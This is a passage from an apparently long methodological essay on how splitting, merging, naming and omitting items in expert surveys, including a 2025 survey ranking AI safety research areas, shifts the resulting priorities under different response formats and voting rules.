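where c is the number of cases she draws on and α is the strength of the adjustment for each option. With α at 1 and five options, someone with five cases has a w of 0.5, and someone with 45 cases has a w of 0.1.

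According to this account, the pull towards equality is sensible, because a person who knows little ought to stay near a neutral starting point. The mistake is to let the organiser's list set that point. The account also implies that longer lists do some harm of their own, because w rises with n when knowledge stays the same. The expert in the earlier example, whose w was 0.4 with five areas, would have a w of 0.52 with eight, and her four evaluation items would total 40% instead of 38%.

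Experiments broadly support the prediction about knowledge. In two of Fox and Clemen's studies, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject. But their final study still found it among top decision analysts, who are experts in how to ask for probabilities. This suggests that knowledge of the subject reduces the bias and that familiarity with the method isn't enough.

Professional experience doesn't always remove the effect. Ding and Feldman describe research by Feng and colleagues in which people selected job candidates from a pool that the researchers had grouped by gender, nationality or university. People tended to choose a more varied set on whichever characteristic defined the groups, and experienced human resources professionals did the same. Grant committees have a similar task, since they pick several proposals from a pool that someone else has sorted under headings. A committee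 may spread its grants over technical methods if the proposals are grouped by method, or over types of harm if the same proposals are grouped that way.

In AI safety surveys, the drift towards equal shares depends heavily on how far respondents stray from their own specialities. An interpretability researcher dividing 100 points over the whole field will know much less about most of the other entries, so her shares for those could end up close to equal. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping respondents to their own categories.

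Even specialists may be short of the relevant kind of knowledge. A car mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start and knows what was wrong with them, but no AI researcher has seen hundreds of research programmes either prevent a catastrophe or fail to. Someone can know all the papers on a subject and still have few cases from which to judge how much the work will reduce the risk of severe harm. If c in the formula counts those cases, it may be small for everybody on the panel.

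### Dividing money

Partition dependence affects choices as well as probability judgements. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) showed in four studies that the grouping of options affects how people divide money among beneficiaries, spread enjoyable experiences over time and choose from a menu. The researchers explain that people like to diversify, so they spread their choices over whichever groups they see. In two further studies, the effect was weaker among people with more experience of telling the options apart and among people with stronger preferences.

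Benartzi and Thaler, in a 2001 paper that Fox and Clemen cite, found that some people saving for retirement divide their contributions evenly across the funds in their employer's plan. The proportion they invest in shares therefore depends on how many of the funds are share funds. Such a saver puts 80% into shares if the plan has four share funds and one bond fund, but 20% if it has one share fund and four bond funds. In the formula, this saver's w is 1.

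Attempts to replicate the studies by Fox and colleagues have had mixed results. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, tried to replicate three of them, including the one on experience. Ding and Feldman describe the later published version, by Li and Feldman, as a successful replication with very large effects overall, though one effect was small. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, examined a different study, in which people choosing sweets from bowls tended to spread their choices across the bowls as well as the kinds of sweet. In three experiments, they found that grouping the sweets didn't reliably change what people chose. They question only the robustness of that experiment, not partition dependence in general.

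Dividing money resembles research funding more than judging probabilities does. A funder has a fixed budget, and each dollar goes to one item, so the shares must add up to the total even when the research areas overlap. Probabilities can also eventually be checked against an outcome, such as whether Sunday was the hottest day of the week. No such outcome will show what share interpretability deserved, so an expert who has drifted towards equal shares receives no correction.

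Funders also have good reasons to spread their money. The first grants in a neglected area may achieve more than later ones, and it is hard to predict which line of work will succeed. An expert who gives similar amounts to every item may therefore be diversifying rather than making an error. But a considered wish to diversify would be based on something other than the list, such as the different ways AI could cause harm, so she would give evaluations research the same total whether it appeared as one item or four. If her total changes with the list, at least one of her answers doesn't reflect that wish.

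How far these results apply to real grants is less clear. Funders take longer to decide than participants in an experiment, and many have the experience and firm preferences that weakened the effect in Fox and colleagues' work. Funders also often choose between proposals instead of dividing a total, and the evidence for an effect on choices is weaker, as in the gamble and sweets examples. The experiments more closely resemble surveys that ask experts to allocate a hypothetical budget. Surveys that ask for separate ratings have no obvious counterpart to equal shares.

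### Weighting the criteria

The same drift towards equality can affect how experts weight the criteria for judging research areas. Organisers who use several criteria sometimes ask the panel for weights that add up to 100%. Fox and Clemen also cite a 1988 paper by Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, in which people gave a criterion more total weight when it was split into more detailed ones.

Suppose an expert thinks that importance and tractability should count equally. If the form lists only those two criteria, she gives each 50%, however strong the pull towards equal shares. If the organisers replace tractability with cost, speed and the availability of researchers, three of the four criteria concern tractability. With w at 0.4, their total weight is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%, and importance falls to 40%.

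A shift of this size can reverse the order of two research areas. Suppose one scores 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, and another scores 3.5 and 4.2. With equal weights, the first leads by 4.00 to 3.85. Now suppose the organisers split tractability into parts, each given the same score as the whole, and the weights shift to 40% for importance and 60% for tractability. The second area then leads by 3.92 to 3.80, although the list of areas and their scores are unchanged.

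The promise score of O'Brien and colleagues doesn't use weights from respondents, so the panel's weights can't drift towards equality, but the organisers alone decide how much each criterion counts. A team that weights its criteria equally is like a saver who divides her money evenly among the funds on offer. If the team starts with two criteria, one of them tractability, and splits tractability into three, its share of the weight rises from 50% to 75%, whatever the experts think it deserves.

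## How splitting an area changes its rank under each response format

Unpacking and partition dependence both change experts' answers. Splitting an area can also change its rank even if experts' beliefs stay the same, because each response format uses a different calculation to turn those beliefs into a ranking. Some calculations favour an area listed as several items, and others penalise it. The same long list could therefore put evaluations at the top of one survey and near the bottom of another.

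### Separate ratings

When experts rate each item separately, splitting an area gives it an advantage even if no score changes, because it has more entries that could reach the top ten.

It also gains from luck. An average from four experts will usually differ a little from the average that a very large panel would give. Six equally good items therefore get six different scores, and the highest of them is probably too high. When different experts rate each item, the best score exceeds the true value by about

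c(k) × SD ÷ √n

Here k is the number of equally good items, n is the number of experts who rate each one, and SD is the standard deviation, or how far individual ratings typically lie from their average. c(k) is the average highest value in k random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. For six items it is 1.27, so with an SD of 1 and four experts per item, the excess is 1.27 × 1 ÷ √4, or about 0.63 of a scale point.

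| Number of items | c(k) | Excess with 4 experts per item | Excess with 16 experts per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

An excess of this size can reverse the order of two areas. Suppose a rival area appears as one item, and a very large panel would score it 0.3 points above evaluations. With four experts per item and an SD of 1, evaluations listed as a single item would outscore the rival about 34% of the time. If the list divided evaluations into six items, at least one of them would outscore the rival about 71% of the time.

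The excess is smaller when the same experts rate all six items, because a generous or harsh scorer shifts all six together. If such habits account for half of the variance (the square of the SD), the excess falls from 0.63 to 0.63 × √0.5, or about 0.45. The top of the scale also limits the excess, since an item with a true score of 4.8 can't gain more than 0.2. Chance also pushes the lowest-scoring of the six items as far below its true value as it lifts the highest-scoring one above it. A finely divided area therefore tends to fill the bottom of a ranking as well as the top, though a funder who reads only the top ten won't see the items at the bottom.

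Part of the gain may be deserved. If one kind of evaluation is truly worth 4.6, it should rank above an area worth 4.3, even if evaluations as a whole are worth only 4.0. But the other area may also have a part worth 4.6, which nobody can see because the list doesn't divide that area.

Separate ratings seem to protect the other areas only partly. A new item takes no points or votes from them, but people rate items relative to the rest of the list. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci asked students to rate how wrong various acts were. The same acts received harsher ratings when the rest of the list was mostly minor offences than when it was mostly serious ones. His range-frequency theory explains such results by treating a rating as a compromise between an item's position in the range from lowest to highest and the proportion of other items that lie below it. Splitting an area changes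 that proportion.

For example, suppose five areas are evenly spaced in value, and an expert rates them from 1 to 5, giving the two considerations equal weight. The middle area lies halfway along the range, with two of the other four areas below it, so she gives it 3.0. If the organisers split the most valued area into six, only two of the other nine areas lie below the original middle area, and her rating of it falls to about 2.4. If they split the least valued area instead, her rating rises to about 3.6.

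When everyone rates the same list, these shifts change the scores but mostly preserve the ranking. They matter more when experts rate different sets of items, as in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. A 4.2 in a category of mostly strong items may then reflect more approval than a 4.2 in a category of mostly weak ones. The evidence comes from students judging everyday matters, and experts' ratings may shift less on a scale with worded points, such as "strongly agree".

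### One choice, or up to three

Splitting an area has the opposite effect when each expert names a single top priority. Suppose 40% choose evaluations, 35% interpretability and 25% security engineering. The organisers then split evaluations into tests of what a model can do and tests of how it behaves, and its supporters divide equally between the two. Interpretability now ranks first with 35%, and the two kinds of evaluation tie for last with 20% each.

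This is vote splitting, a familiar problem in elections. In *Independence of clones as a criterion for voting rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls using it deliberately when he was 12. He and Michelle were the nominees for class treasurer, so he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If all of Charlotte's voters preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot. Survey organisers can accidentally split support for a research area in the same way by listing it as several areas.

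If experts may choose up to three items, as in the 2026 poll of AI safety leaders, splitting an area can raise or lower its rank. Suppose 60 of 100 experts favour evaluations, then interpretability, then security. The other 40 favour interpretability, then security, then tools for human oversight. All 100 experts choose interpretability and security, 60 choose evaluations and 40 choose oversight tools.

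Now suppose the list divides evaluations into three kinds. If the 60 supporters choose their three favourite items, they choose all three kinds of evaluation. Each kind gets 60 choices and every other item gets 40, so evaluations take the first three places. If the supporters spread their choices instead, each might pick one kind of evaluation plus interpretability and security. Each kind then gets about 20 choices, and evaluations come last. The experts hold the same views about the field in both cases and differ only in how they use their three choices.

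Approval voting would help because it lets people choose as many items as they like, so supporters of evaluations can choose every kind without giving up interpretability. Tideman points out that this works only when voters see no difference at all between the similar options. People who prefer one of them may choose only that one, and their votes split as before.

### Points from rankings

If experts rank the items, the organisers have to combine the rankings. One method, the Borda count, gives an item one point for every item ranked below it on each ballot. If three experts rank area A above area B and two rank B above A, A wins by 3 points to 2.

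The organisers now add a clone of B, an item so similar that every expert places the two next to each other. Suppose all five put the clone just below B. The three who prefer A rank A, B, clone, each giving 2 points to A and 1 to B. The other two rank B, clone, A, each giving 2 points to B and none to A. B now wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five experts still prefer A.

B gains a point on every ballot because the experts all rank it above its clone, while A gains a point only on the ballots that place it above both. If the experts had no consistent preference between B and its clone, the two would share the gain and average 4.5 points each, and A would keep its lead with 6. Borda points therefore favour a split area most when the experts agree on which part is best, as they might if one item is a well-known programme and the other a minor variation on it.

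Splitting one area can also reverse the order of two others. Suppose five experts rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. A wins with 10 points, B has 9 and C has 2. If the organisers split C into two items that everyone ranks next to each other and in the same order, A has 15 points and B has 16. Five of the seven experts still prefer A to B, but B wins because the other two now rank two items between B and A instead of one.

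### Paired and best-worst choices

Best-worst questions resemble paired choices, but show a few items at a time and ask for the most and least important. Organisers can analyse both formats with a logit model, which gives every item a positive weight and assumes that

probability of choosing an item = its weight ÷ total weight of the items shown

If three areas have equal weights, an expert shown all three is equally likely to choose any of them, so each has a share of one third. Splitting one of them into two equivalent items gives four items with a share of one quarter each, so the split area's total share rises to one half. With five equal areas and one of them split into six items, the split area's share would rise from 20% to 60%. The shift would be just as large if experts ignored their beliefs and gave every item an equal share, but here each expert has answered every question honestly.

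Economists know this as the red bus and blue bus problem. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, describes commuters who can drive or take a blue bus. If they are r times as likely to drive, the car's share is r ÷ (r + 1). Now suppose a red bus is added that is otherwise identical. If commuters don't care about color, bus riders should split between the two buses and drivers should keep driving. But the logit model keeps the ratio between car and blue bus at r and gives the red bus the same share as the blue one, so the car's share falls to r ÷ (r + 2). If the car and the blue bus were equally popular, the car's share would fall from one half to one third.

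The model behaves this way because it assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. According to lecture notes by Rodríguez, Luce derived the logit formula from this requirement in 1959. The assumption lets an analyst calculate the shares for a list that nobody has seen, but it causes errors when the analyst shortens a list. Suppose half of commuters drive, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus. If the analyst deletes the red bus, the model predicts that two thirds will drive, although the red bus passengers would presumably take the blue one. A survey analyst who deletes one of two similar research areas and recalculates the shares makes the same mistake.

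Sometimes the larger total is correct. Betancourt notes that a second bus could reasonably attract drivers if it shortened the wait or added seats. Likewise, a second kind of interpretability research might deserve its own share if it prevents a different kind of failure. But the logit model gives the second item its full weight whether or not it adds anything.

Models that group similar options avoid this. *Nested logit models*, a set of lecture slides by Bierlaire, introduces one such model through the bus problem. The model has an extra parameter, here called λ, which is 1 when options within a group are no more alike than any others and approaches 0 as they become interchangeable. If one of three equal areas is listed as two items, its total share is 2^λ ÷ (2 + 2^λ), which is 50% when λ is 1, 41% when λ is 0.5 and close to 33% when λ is near 0. For real sub-areas, λ probably lies between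 0 and 1.

So far each item has kept its own weight, and only the shares have changed. If experts disagree, splitting can also change the order of the weights. Researchers have studied this most closely in the training of language models, where developers show people pairs of answers, fit a logit model to their preferences and use the fitted values to guide training. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) analyses the standard version of this method, which includes a small penalty for extreme values. If the data cover every pair equally, the method ranks the options by average win rate, as the Borda count does.

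Among the five experts who ranked A, B and the clone, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B before the clone is added, and 60% against both B and the clone afterwards. B wins 40% against A but 100% against its clone, because every expert slightly prefers B to the clone, so its average win rate is 70%. The standard method therefore ranks B first, even though many of its wins are against the clone and don't show whether B is better than A.

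Procaccia and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and acted as people with different tastes in food, art and romance. The standard method, trained on the original descriptions, gave the highest average score to those about romance. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, it gave the highest average score to those about art. A version that gave less weight to descriptions similar to others produced roughly the same scores with and without the copies. The researchers built the example to show that the problem can occur, and say it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

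*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same distinction between effects on the scores of individual answers and effects on the total probability of a group of near-copies. In a priority survey, a change in individual scores reorders the published list, while a change in a group's total matters to a funder who divides a budget in proportion to the areas' shares.

### Methods that withstand clones

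Tideman's paper gives the standard definition of a method that avoids these problems. A group of options are clones if no voter places any other option between them or tied with them. A method has independence of clones if removing one clone never changes whether any option outside the group wins, and if, whenever a clone won before the removal, one of the remaining clones wins afterwards.

Tideman examined 13 existing methods and found only two that pass, one of which declares a tie whenever the leading options beat each other in a circle. The other is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to that voter's next choice. Suppose evaluations get 40% of first places as a single item, and splitting them leaves 21% for one kind and 19% for the other. When the second kind is eliminated, its ballots go to the first, which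 then has 40% again, and the contest continues as if evaluations had never been split.

Tideman also proposed a method called ranked pairs. The organisers compare every two items by majority, then accept the results in order of margin, largest first, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. In the example with five experts, B beats its clone 5 to 0, and A beats each of them 3 to 2. None of these results conflict, so A stays first, with B second and the clone third. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, added a tie-breaking rule that removed the last exceptions. Schulze's method, which compares chains of majority victories, is also independent of clones. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) notes that the effect of clones on the chance of winning varies among the methods that are not independent, including the single vote and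 the Borda count.

But independence of clones protects only the winner, and a priority survey usually publishes a top ten. If every expert thinks evaluations matter most and the list has six kinds, ranked pairs will put them in the first six places. The single transferable vote, a version of instant runoff that fills several places, can limit this. An item needs a set number of votes to win a place, and once it has them, only the surplus passes to the next choices on its ballots. With 100 experts and five places, an item needs 17 votes, so forty experts who rank every kind of evaluation above everything else can secure two places by themselves, whether the list has two kinds or six. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that, among methods that repeatedly eliminate the option with the lowest score, only the single transferable vote has an independence-of-clones property.

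### Areas that are only nearly clones

Two research areas are exact clones only if every expert ranks them next to each other, which is unlikely. An expert on deception might rank tests for deception first and tests of persuasion fifteenth. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, tested what happens to clone-proof methods when options are only nearly clones. He measured closeness in two ways, by the share of voters who don't rank the two options next to each other, and by the average number of options that voters place between them. Two options can be close by the first measure and far apart by the second. If nine out of ten voters rank them together but the tenth puts 98 others between them, the first measure is 0.1 and the second is 9.8.

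His mathematical result is discouraging. With four or more options, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's method can all fail even when only a tiny share of voters separate the two near-clones. One of his examples, with 45 voters, shows how this happens under instant runoff:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, C, D |
| 10 | B, A, C, D |
| 10 | D, A, B, C |
| 11 | C, D, A, B |
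| 2 | A, D, B, C |
| 2 | B, D, A, C |

A and B are near-clones, since all but four voters rank them next to each other. With all four options on the ballot, D has the fewest first places and drops out. Its votes go to A, which eventually wins. If the organisers list only one of A and B, two voters who had put the omitted option first switch to D. C then drops out instead of D, and D wins by 23 votes to 22. Listing both near-clones therefore changes the result in their favour, even though exact clones would not have had this effect under the same method.

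Real rankings are more reassuring. Delemazure analysed 1,070 sets of rankings from Scottish local elections and found no exact clones, even among candidates of the same party. Near-clones were common, and 99.4% of the 664 closest pairs came from the same party. In a second dataset, groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise their views. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these groups, compared with about 17% expected from random rankings.

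Delemazure then removed one of each pair of near-clones that at most 20% of voters had separated, and checked whether the outcome stayed the same. In the Scottish data, it stayed the same in 94% of cases under instant runoff and ranked pairs, but in 84% under the Borda count and the single vote. For the statements, it stayed the same in 85% of cases under instant runoff, 83% under ranked pairs, 71% under the Borda count and 73% under the single vote. The statements are the better guide to expert surveys because the groups were small and the items similar. Even instant runoff and ranked pairs gave a different outcome for them about one time in six.

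The table shows the effect of splitting one area while experts' beliefs stay the same. Splitting changes the experts' answers only in the row on dividing points.

| Response format | Effect on the split area | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | Usually gains | It has more items that can reach the top, and with few experts the best of several scores is probably too high |
| Single choice | Loses | Its supporters divide their votes among its parts |
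| Choice of up to three | Gains or loses | Supporters may spend all their choices on its parts, or only one |
| Division of 100 points | Total share rises, but each part gets less than the whole did | Answers drift towards equal shares for every listed item |
| Ranking with Borda points | Best part usually gains, and the order of other areas can change | Each extra item gives a point to every item ranked above it |
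| Ranking with instant runoff or ranked pairs | Exact clones don't affect which area wins, near-clones occasionally do | Votes pass between the parts, or majorities decide each pair separately |
| Paired or best-worst choices with a logit model | Total share rises and each part's share falls, and the order can change if experts disagree | The model treats similar items as unrelated, and wins against a near-copy raise an item's score |

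## Labels, descriptions and missing items

A list can change the answers even if nobody splits or merges an area. The organisers may leave out an area, give one a name that attracts or puts off respondents, or describe one in words that happen to match the question.

### Questions with and without a list

A survey question is closed if respondents choose from listed answers, and open if they answer in their own words. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared the two in a split-ballot experiment in 1979. Two groups said what they would most prefer in a job, but only one group saw a card with five possible answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982) report the results in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*.

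| Answer | With the card | Without the card |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% (counted as "stimulating work") |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% (counted as "opportunity for promotion") |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | not on the card | 17.0% |
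| Pleasant or enjoyable work | not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | not on the card | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of people who weren't shown the card gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with only 1% of those who were. With the card, accomplishment gained about 38 points and advancement about 15, while income and job security gained almost nothing. People who would have asked for enjoyable or satisfying work probably chose the closest answer on the card. Advancement ranked above income when people saw the card, but far below income when they didn't. Some of this may be due to how the researchers sorted the free answers, since "opportunity for promotion" could be narrower than "chances for advancement".

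If supporters of a missing research area behave in the same way, they will mostly support the most similar area on the list. In the 2026 poll of AI safety leaders, for example, anyone who wanted an entry for a slowdown in AI development may have chosen advocacy or policy work instead.

Schuman and Presser wondered whether they had picked poor answers for the card, so they ran two more experiments with a new list based on the answers people had given without a list. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the shares for the five answers common to both versions still differed between them.

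The list also affected comparisons between groups. Men were more likely than women to choose income and advancement from the first card, but answers to the open question showed no such difference. A priority survey could therefore find a disagreement between academics and industry researchers that depends on which items it lists.

### How rarely people choose "other"

Respondents don't use catch-all items much, so adding one may not make up for areas missing from a list. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* (2021) describes a poll that asked which issue mattered most to voters in the 2008 presidential election. One version listed five issues and also accepted others, while the other had no list. The economy was chosen by 58% of people when it was listed and named by 35% when there was no list. Only 8% gave an issue outside the five when they saw the list, compared with 43%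 when they didn't.

In 1987 Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested a deliberately bad list. They asked Americans for the country's most important problem and offered the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution, adding that people could name a different problem. Fewer than 3% of people named any of the four when asked an open question, but 60% chose one of them from the list. Most of the other 40% or so named a different problem, a much larger proportion than in Pew's poll, so people do notice when a list is poor, even though most still chose from it.

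These results could mean that a list restricts people's answers or that it reminds them of things they would have left out. A voter who hears "the economy" may realise that it did matter most to her, in which case the closed question gives the better answer. Researchers who study newspaper readership use this kind of reminder. People report more reading when shown a list of titles than they do unprompted, though Kalton and Schuman note that some of the increase may come from misremembered dates. Opinions are harder to check than reading because there is no outside record of what a person thinks. Schuman and Presser had indirect evidence that well-made closed questions sometimes produce more valid answers than open ones.

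Open questions have some support too. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) tested experimentally whether people's free answers reflect the concerns that matter to them, and concluded that on balance they do. But the wording of an open question also matters. For decades, few Americans mentioned global warming or the environment when pollsters asked for the most important problem facing the country today. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) found more concern about both with a reworded question. Open questions also still need a taxonomy, because someone has to sort the answers into categories afterwards. That person may misread what a respondent meant, as a book review from Rosenfeld Media points out.

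In a survey with separate ratings, supporters of a missing area have no vote to move elsewhere, though they may rate a related area higher because of it. O'Brien and colleagues asked about missing areas in a text box that respondents reached only after rating every item in a category. By then, respondents had spent several minutes thinking about the field as the list divided it. They suggested 16 areas, probably fewer than they would have if an open question had come first.

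### The name of an area

Pollsters have often found that changing an option's name changes the answer. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy. Domestic policy led by 52% to 34%. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", which was part of foreign policy, 52% chose the war on terrorism and 33% chose domestic policy. These answers may be consistent, since someone could care about terrorism but very little about the rest of foreign policy. But reporting only one version would have misrepresented what people wanted.

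Some names differ in tone but barely in content. In a 2005 survey, 51% of people favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". Several experiments have found much more support for expanding "assistance to the poor" than for expanding "welfare".

Respondents can also interpret the same word more or less broadly. *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (Singer and Couper, 2017) gives the example of "abortion", which some people may take to include preventing conception after unprotected sex. Similarly, one AI researcher might take "alignment" to mean getting a model to follow its developers' instructions, while another might also include the question of whose values the model should have. Their ratings of alignment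 would then differ even if they agreed on how important each piece of research was.

How people interpret a broad name also depends more on the items around it. Kalton and Schuman describe two cases, on abortion and on driving standards, in which asking a specific question first changed answers to a general one, while answers to the specific question were the same in either order. The items before "Transparency" might likewise affect how experts interpret it, while "Cyber evaluations" would be less affected. O'Brien and colleagues randomised the order of items, which spreads such effects across the list without removing them.

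### Three names for one survey

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues has three names: "AI Reliability & Security" in the report, "AI Safety & Security" at ICML, and "AI Assurance and Reliability Research Priorities Survey" on the welcome page that respondents read.

"Assurance" suggests testing and audits, and "reliability" suggests systems that work as intended. To many researchers, "AI safety" also suggests catastrophe and loss of human control. The survey's name could have influenced which of the 515 people invited took part and what the 53 participants thought it was about. Readers of the ICML title may take the ranking as experts' opinion on what AI safety needs, although the experts answered under a different heading.

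Every respondent saw the same welcome page, so the name can explain a difference between two items only if it suited one better than the other. It may have done so here, since evaluations fit "assurance" better than decision theory does, and evaluations did well. Other wording in the questionnaire probably weakened any such effect, because the welcome page gave the aim as reducing the risk of severe harm, and four of the 20 category names still contained "safety" or "alignment".

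### Techniques and goals

Some survey items are named after a technique. In "Debate", several AI models criticise each other's reasoning while a person judges the arguments. In "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", weaker AI systems help to train stronger ones by breaking hard tasks into parts that are easier to check. Others are named after a goal, such as "Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents", which concerns tools for tracking language models that carry out tasks on their own. The monitoring item ranked 4th, Debate 32nd and Iterated Distillation and Amplification 47th.

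The importance question is about the benefit of solving an area's core problems, which is a reason to expect such a gap. When an area is named after a goal, solving its core problems is almost the same as achieving the goal. A respondent rating an area named after a technique may suppose only that the technique works, and she still has to decide which dangers it would prevent. O'Brien and colleagues could have called the debate item "Checking AI answers that people cannot verify alone", which would have made success sound more valuable without changing the research.

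The scores are consistent with a label effect but don't establish one. The areas differ in substance, and an expert could reasonably think that monitoring agents matters more than debate. The ratings also came from different groups, because monitoring was in the agents category and the two techniques were in the scalable oversight category. Within scalable oversight, the pattern is partly reversed. "Better elicitation mechanisms from humans", which describes an aim, scored 3.6 for importance, below Debate (4.1) and Iterated Distillation and Amplification (4.0). About ten people rated each of the three.

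Items that cover similar work under different names allow a closer comparison. O'Brien and colleagues mention an important overlap between agent monitoring and "Control mechanisms for untrusted models". The control item ranked 15th, with almost the same tractability score as agent monitoring but an importance score two-thirds of a point lower. "Cyber evaluations" and "Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities" were in different categories and had nearly the same scores. Of two items on poisoned training data, the one listed under robustness ranked 36th and the one under cybersecurity ranked 52nd. Respondents rated the cybersecurity item slightly more important but much less tractable. Nine people rated agent monitoring, but only four rated each of the other items. If one of four raters moves one step on the scale, the average changes by 0.25, so chance could explain most of these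 differences.

### Names that match the question

Some names suggest harm on the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' threshold, 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, more readily than others. "CBRN evaluations", for example, are tests of what a model knows about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. A respondent who reads this name is already thinking of a mass-casualty event when she reaches the importance question.

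She gets no such help with "Implicit bias of optimization algorithms", the study of why training methods favour some solutions over others. To connect this to 100 deaths, she has to reason that understanding training better could help developers predict how a model will behave in new situations, that this could reveal a dangerous flaw, and that they would then fix it before anyone was hurt. She may well be able to work this out, but for the other item the survey makes the connection for her.

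When the panel is small, a few missed connections can change an area's rank. Suppose four experts would each give an area 5 for importance if they thought of how it prevents a catastrophe, but one doesn't think of it and gives 3. The average falls from 5.0 to 4.5. With a tractability score of 4.25, the promise score falls from 21.25 to about 19.1, enough to move the area from first to fifth place in the published ranking.

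The descriptions can have the same effect as the names. The CBRN item's description covers both assessing a model's understanding of hazardous materials and "ensuring it cannot be easily leveraged to facilitate harmful acts". The second part goes beyond evaluation, because preventing misuse takes further steps, such as changing the model or restricting access to it. By contrast, the description of "Cyber evaluations" includes only assessing what a model can do.

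O'Brien and colleagues interpret the high scores for work on weapons, hacking and deception as a preference for practical research over theory. Names that match the rating criterion could produce the same pattern, because practical areas often name a danger and theoretical ones usually name a mathematical subject. But this can't be the whole explanation, since an area can score highly without naming a danger. Two such areas, one on forecasting new abilities as models grow and the other on how language models reason, reached the maximum of 5.00 for importance. Only three people rated the importance of each, so this is weak evidence.

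Some areas would score low under any name. Fairness research, for instance, mostly addresses small harms to many people, which count for little when importance is defined by a threshold of 100 deaths. To measure the effect of the name alone, organisers would have to change an area's name while keeping the work it covers and the definition of importance the same.

### What experts know

Most of the experiments on names tested the general public, often on subjects that provoke strong feelings. Experts could reply that they already know the work and don't need a name to tell them what it is. O'Brien and colleagues kept respondents to their own categories, showed a description beside each item, offered "Don't Know" as an answer and let respondents skip anything unfamiliar.

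The "Don't Know" option probably reduced the number of experts who rated areas they were unfamiliar with. Schuman and Presser asked people about two proposed laws that few, if any, would have heard of, and 30% still gave an opinion. When the question explicitly offered "no opinion" as an answer, 10% or less did. The survey also asked experts to rate their agreement with a statement about importance, and people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Kalton and Schuman give an example in which 59.6% of people agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, but only 43.2% disagreed with the opposite statement. According to Pew Research Center, less educated and less informed people are more prone to this, so AI researchers should be less affected.

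Education doesn't seem to give the same protection against wording. In surveys of American adults in 1984, 1985 and 1986, small changes in the names of government spending programmes consistently changed support for them, including among more educated people and those with more stable opinions. Knowing the facts may not protect people either. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Some people may not have expected thousands of deaths, but others, though they knew that soldiers die in wars, probably gave casualties less thought until the question mentioned them.

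People can ignore a description when they already know the term. The 1966 sample census of England and Wales gave householders a detailed definition of a room, yet about one in six reported the wrong number of rooms. The researchers who checked the answers concluded that people already knew how many rooms they had by their own definition and disregarded the official one. An expert who has worked on debate for years may likewise skip the two lines under the label "Debate" and rate the version she knows, including its disappointing experiments. Someone new to the subject would have to rely on the description.

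Listing a technique by name could also raise its ratings from specialists, who recognise their own area more quickly under its usual name than under a general goal and may rate it generously as a result. O'Brien and colleagues say they can't check whether respondents favoured their own areas, because the survey was anonymous.

The survey is too small to show how much labels, descriptions and missing items affect its rankings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a split-ballot experiment comparing two names for the same item would need about 63 experts per name to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in average ratings. No item in the survey received more than 16 ratings.

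## The 2025 ranking of 105 research areas, recalculated with areas merged

O'Brien and colleagues published average scores for every research area that enough experts rated, so anyone can merge areas and recalculate the ranking. The new ranking shows which of the survey's conclusions depend on how many entries each subject received, though it can't show how the experts would have rated a shorter list.

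### From an overview to a questionnaire

O'Brien and colleagues based the survey's list mainly on *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), which they chose because it was clearly structured and specific to language models. It describes 18 challenges, divides each into smaller headings and poses more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a dissertation. Two other taxonomies from 2024 also influenced the list. In October and November 2024, O'Brien and colleagues asked about 15 experts individually whether the items were relevant, clear and complete. In December they tried the questionnaire on a small group, then improved the wording of the scales, descriptions and instructions. They don't report testing a different division of the field.

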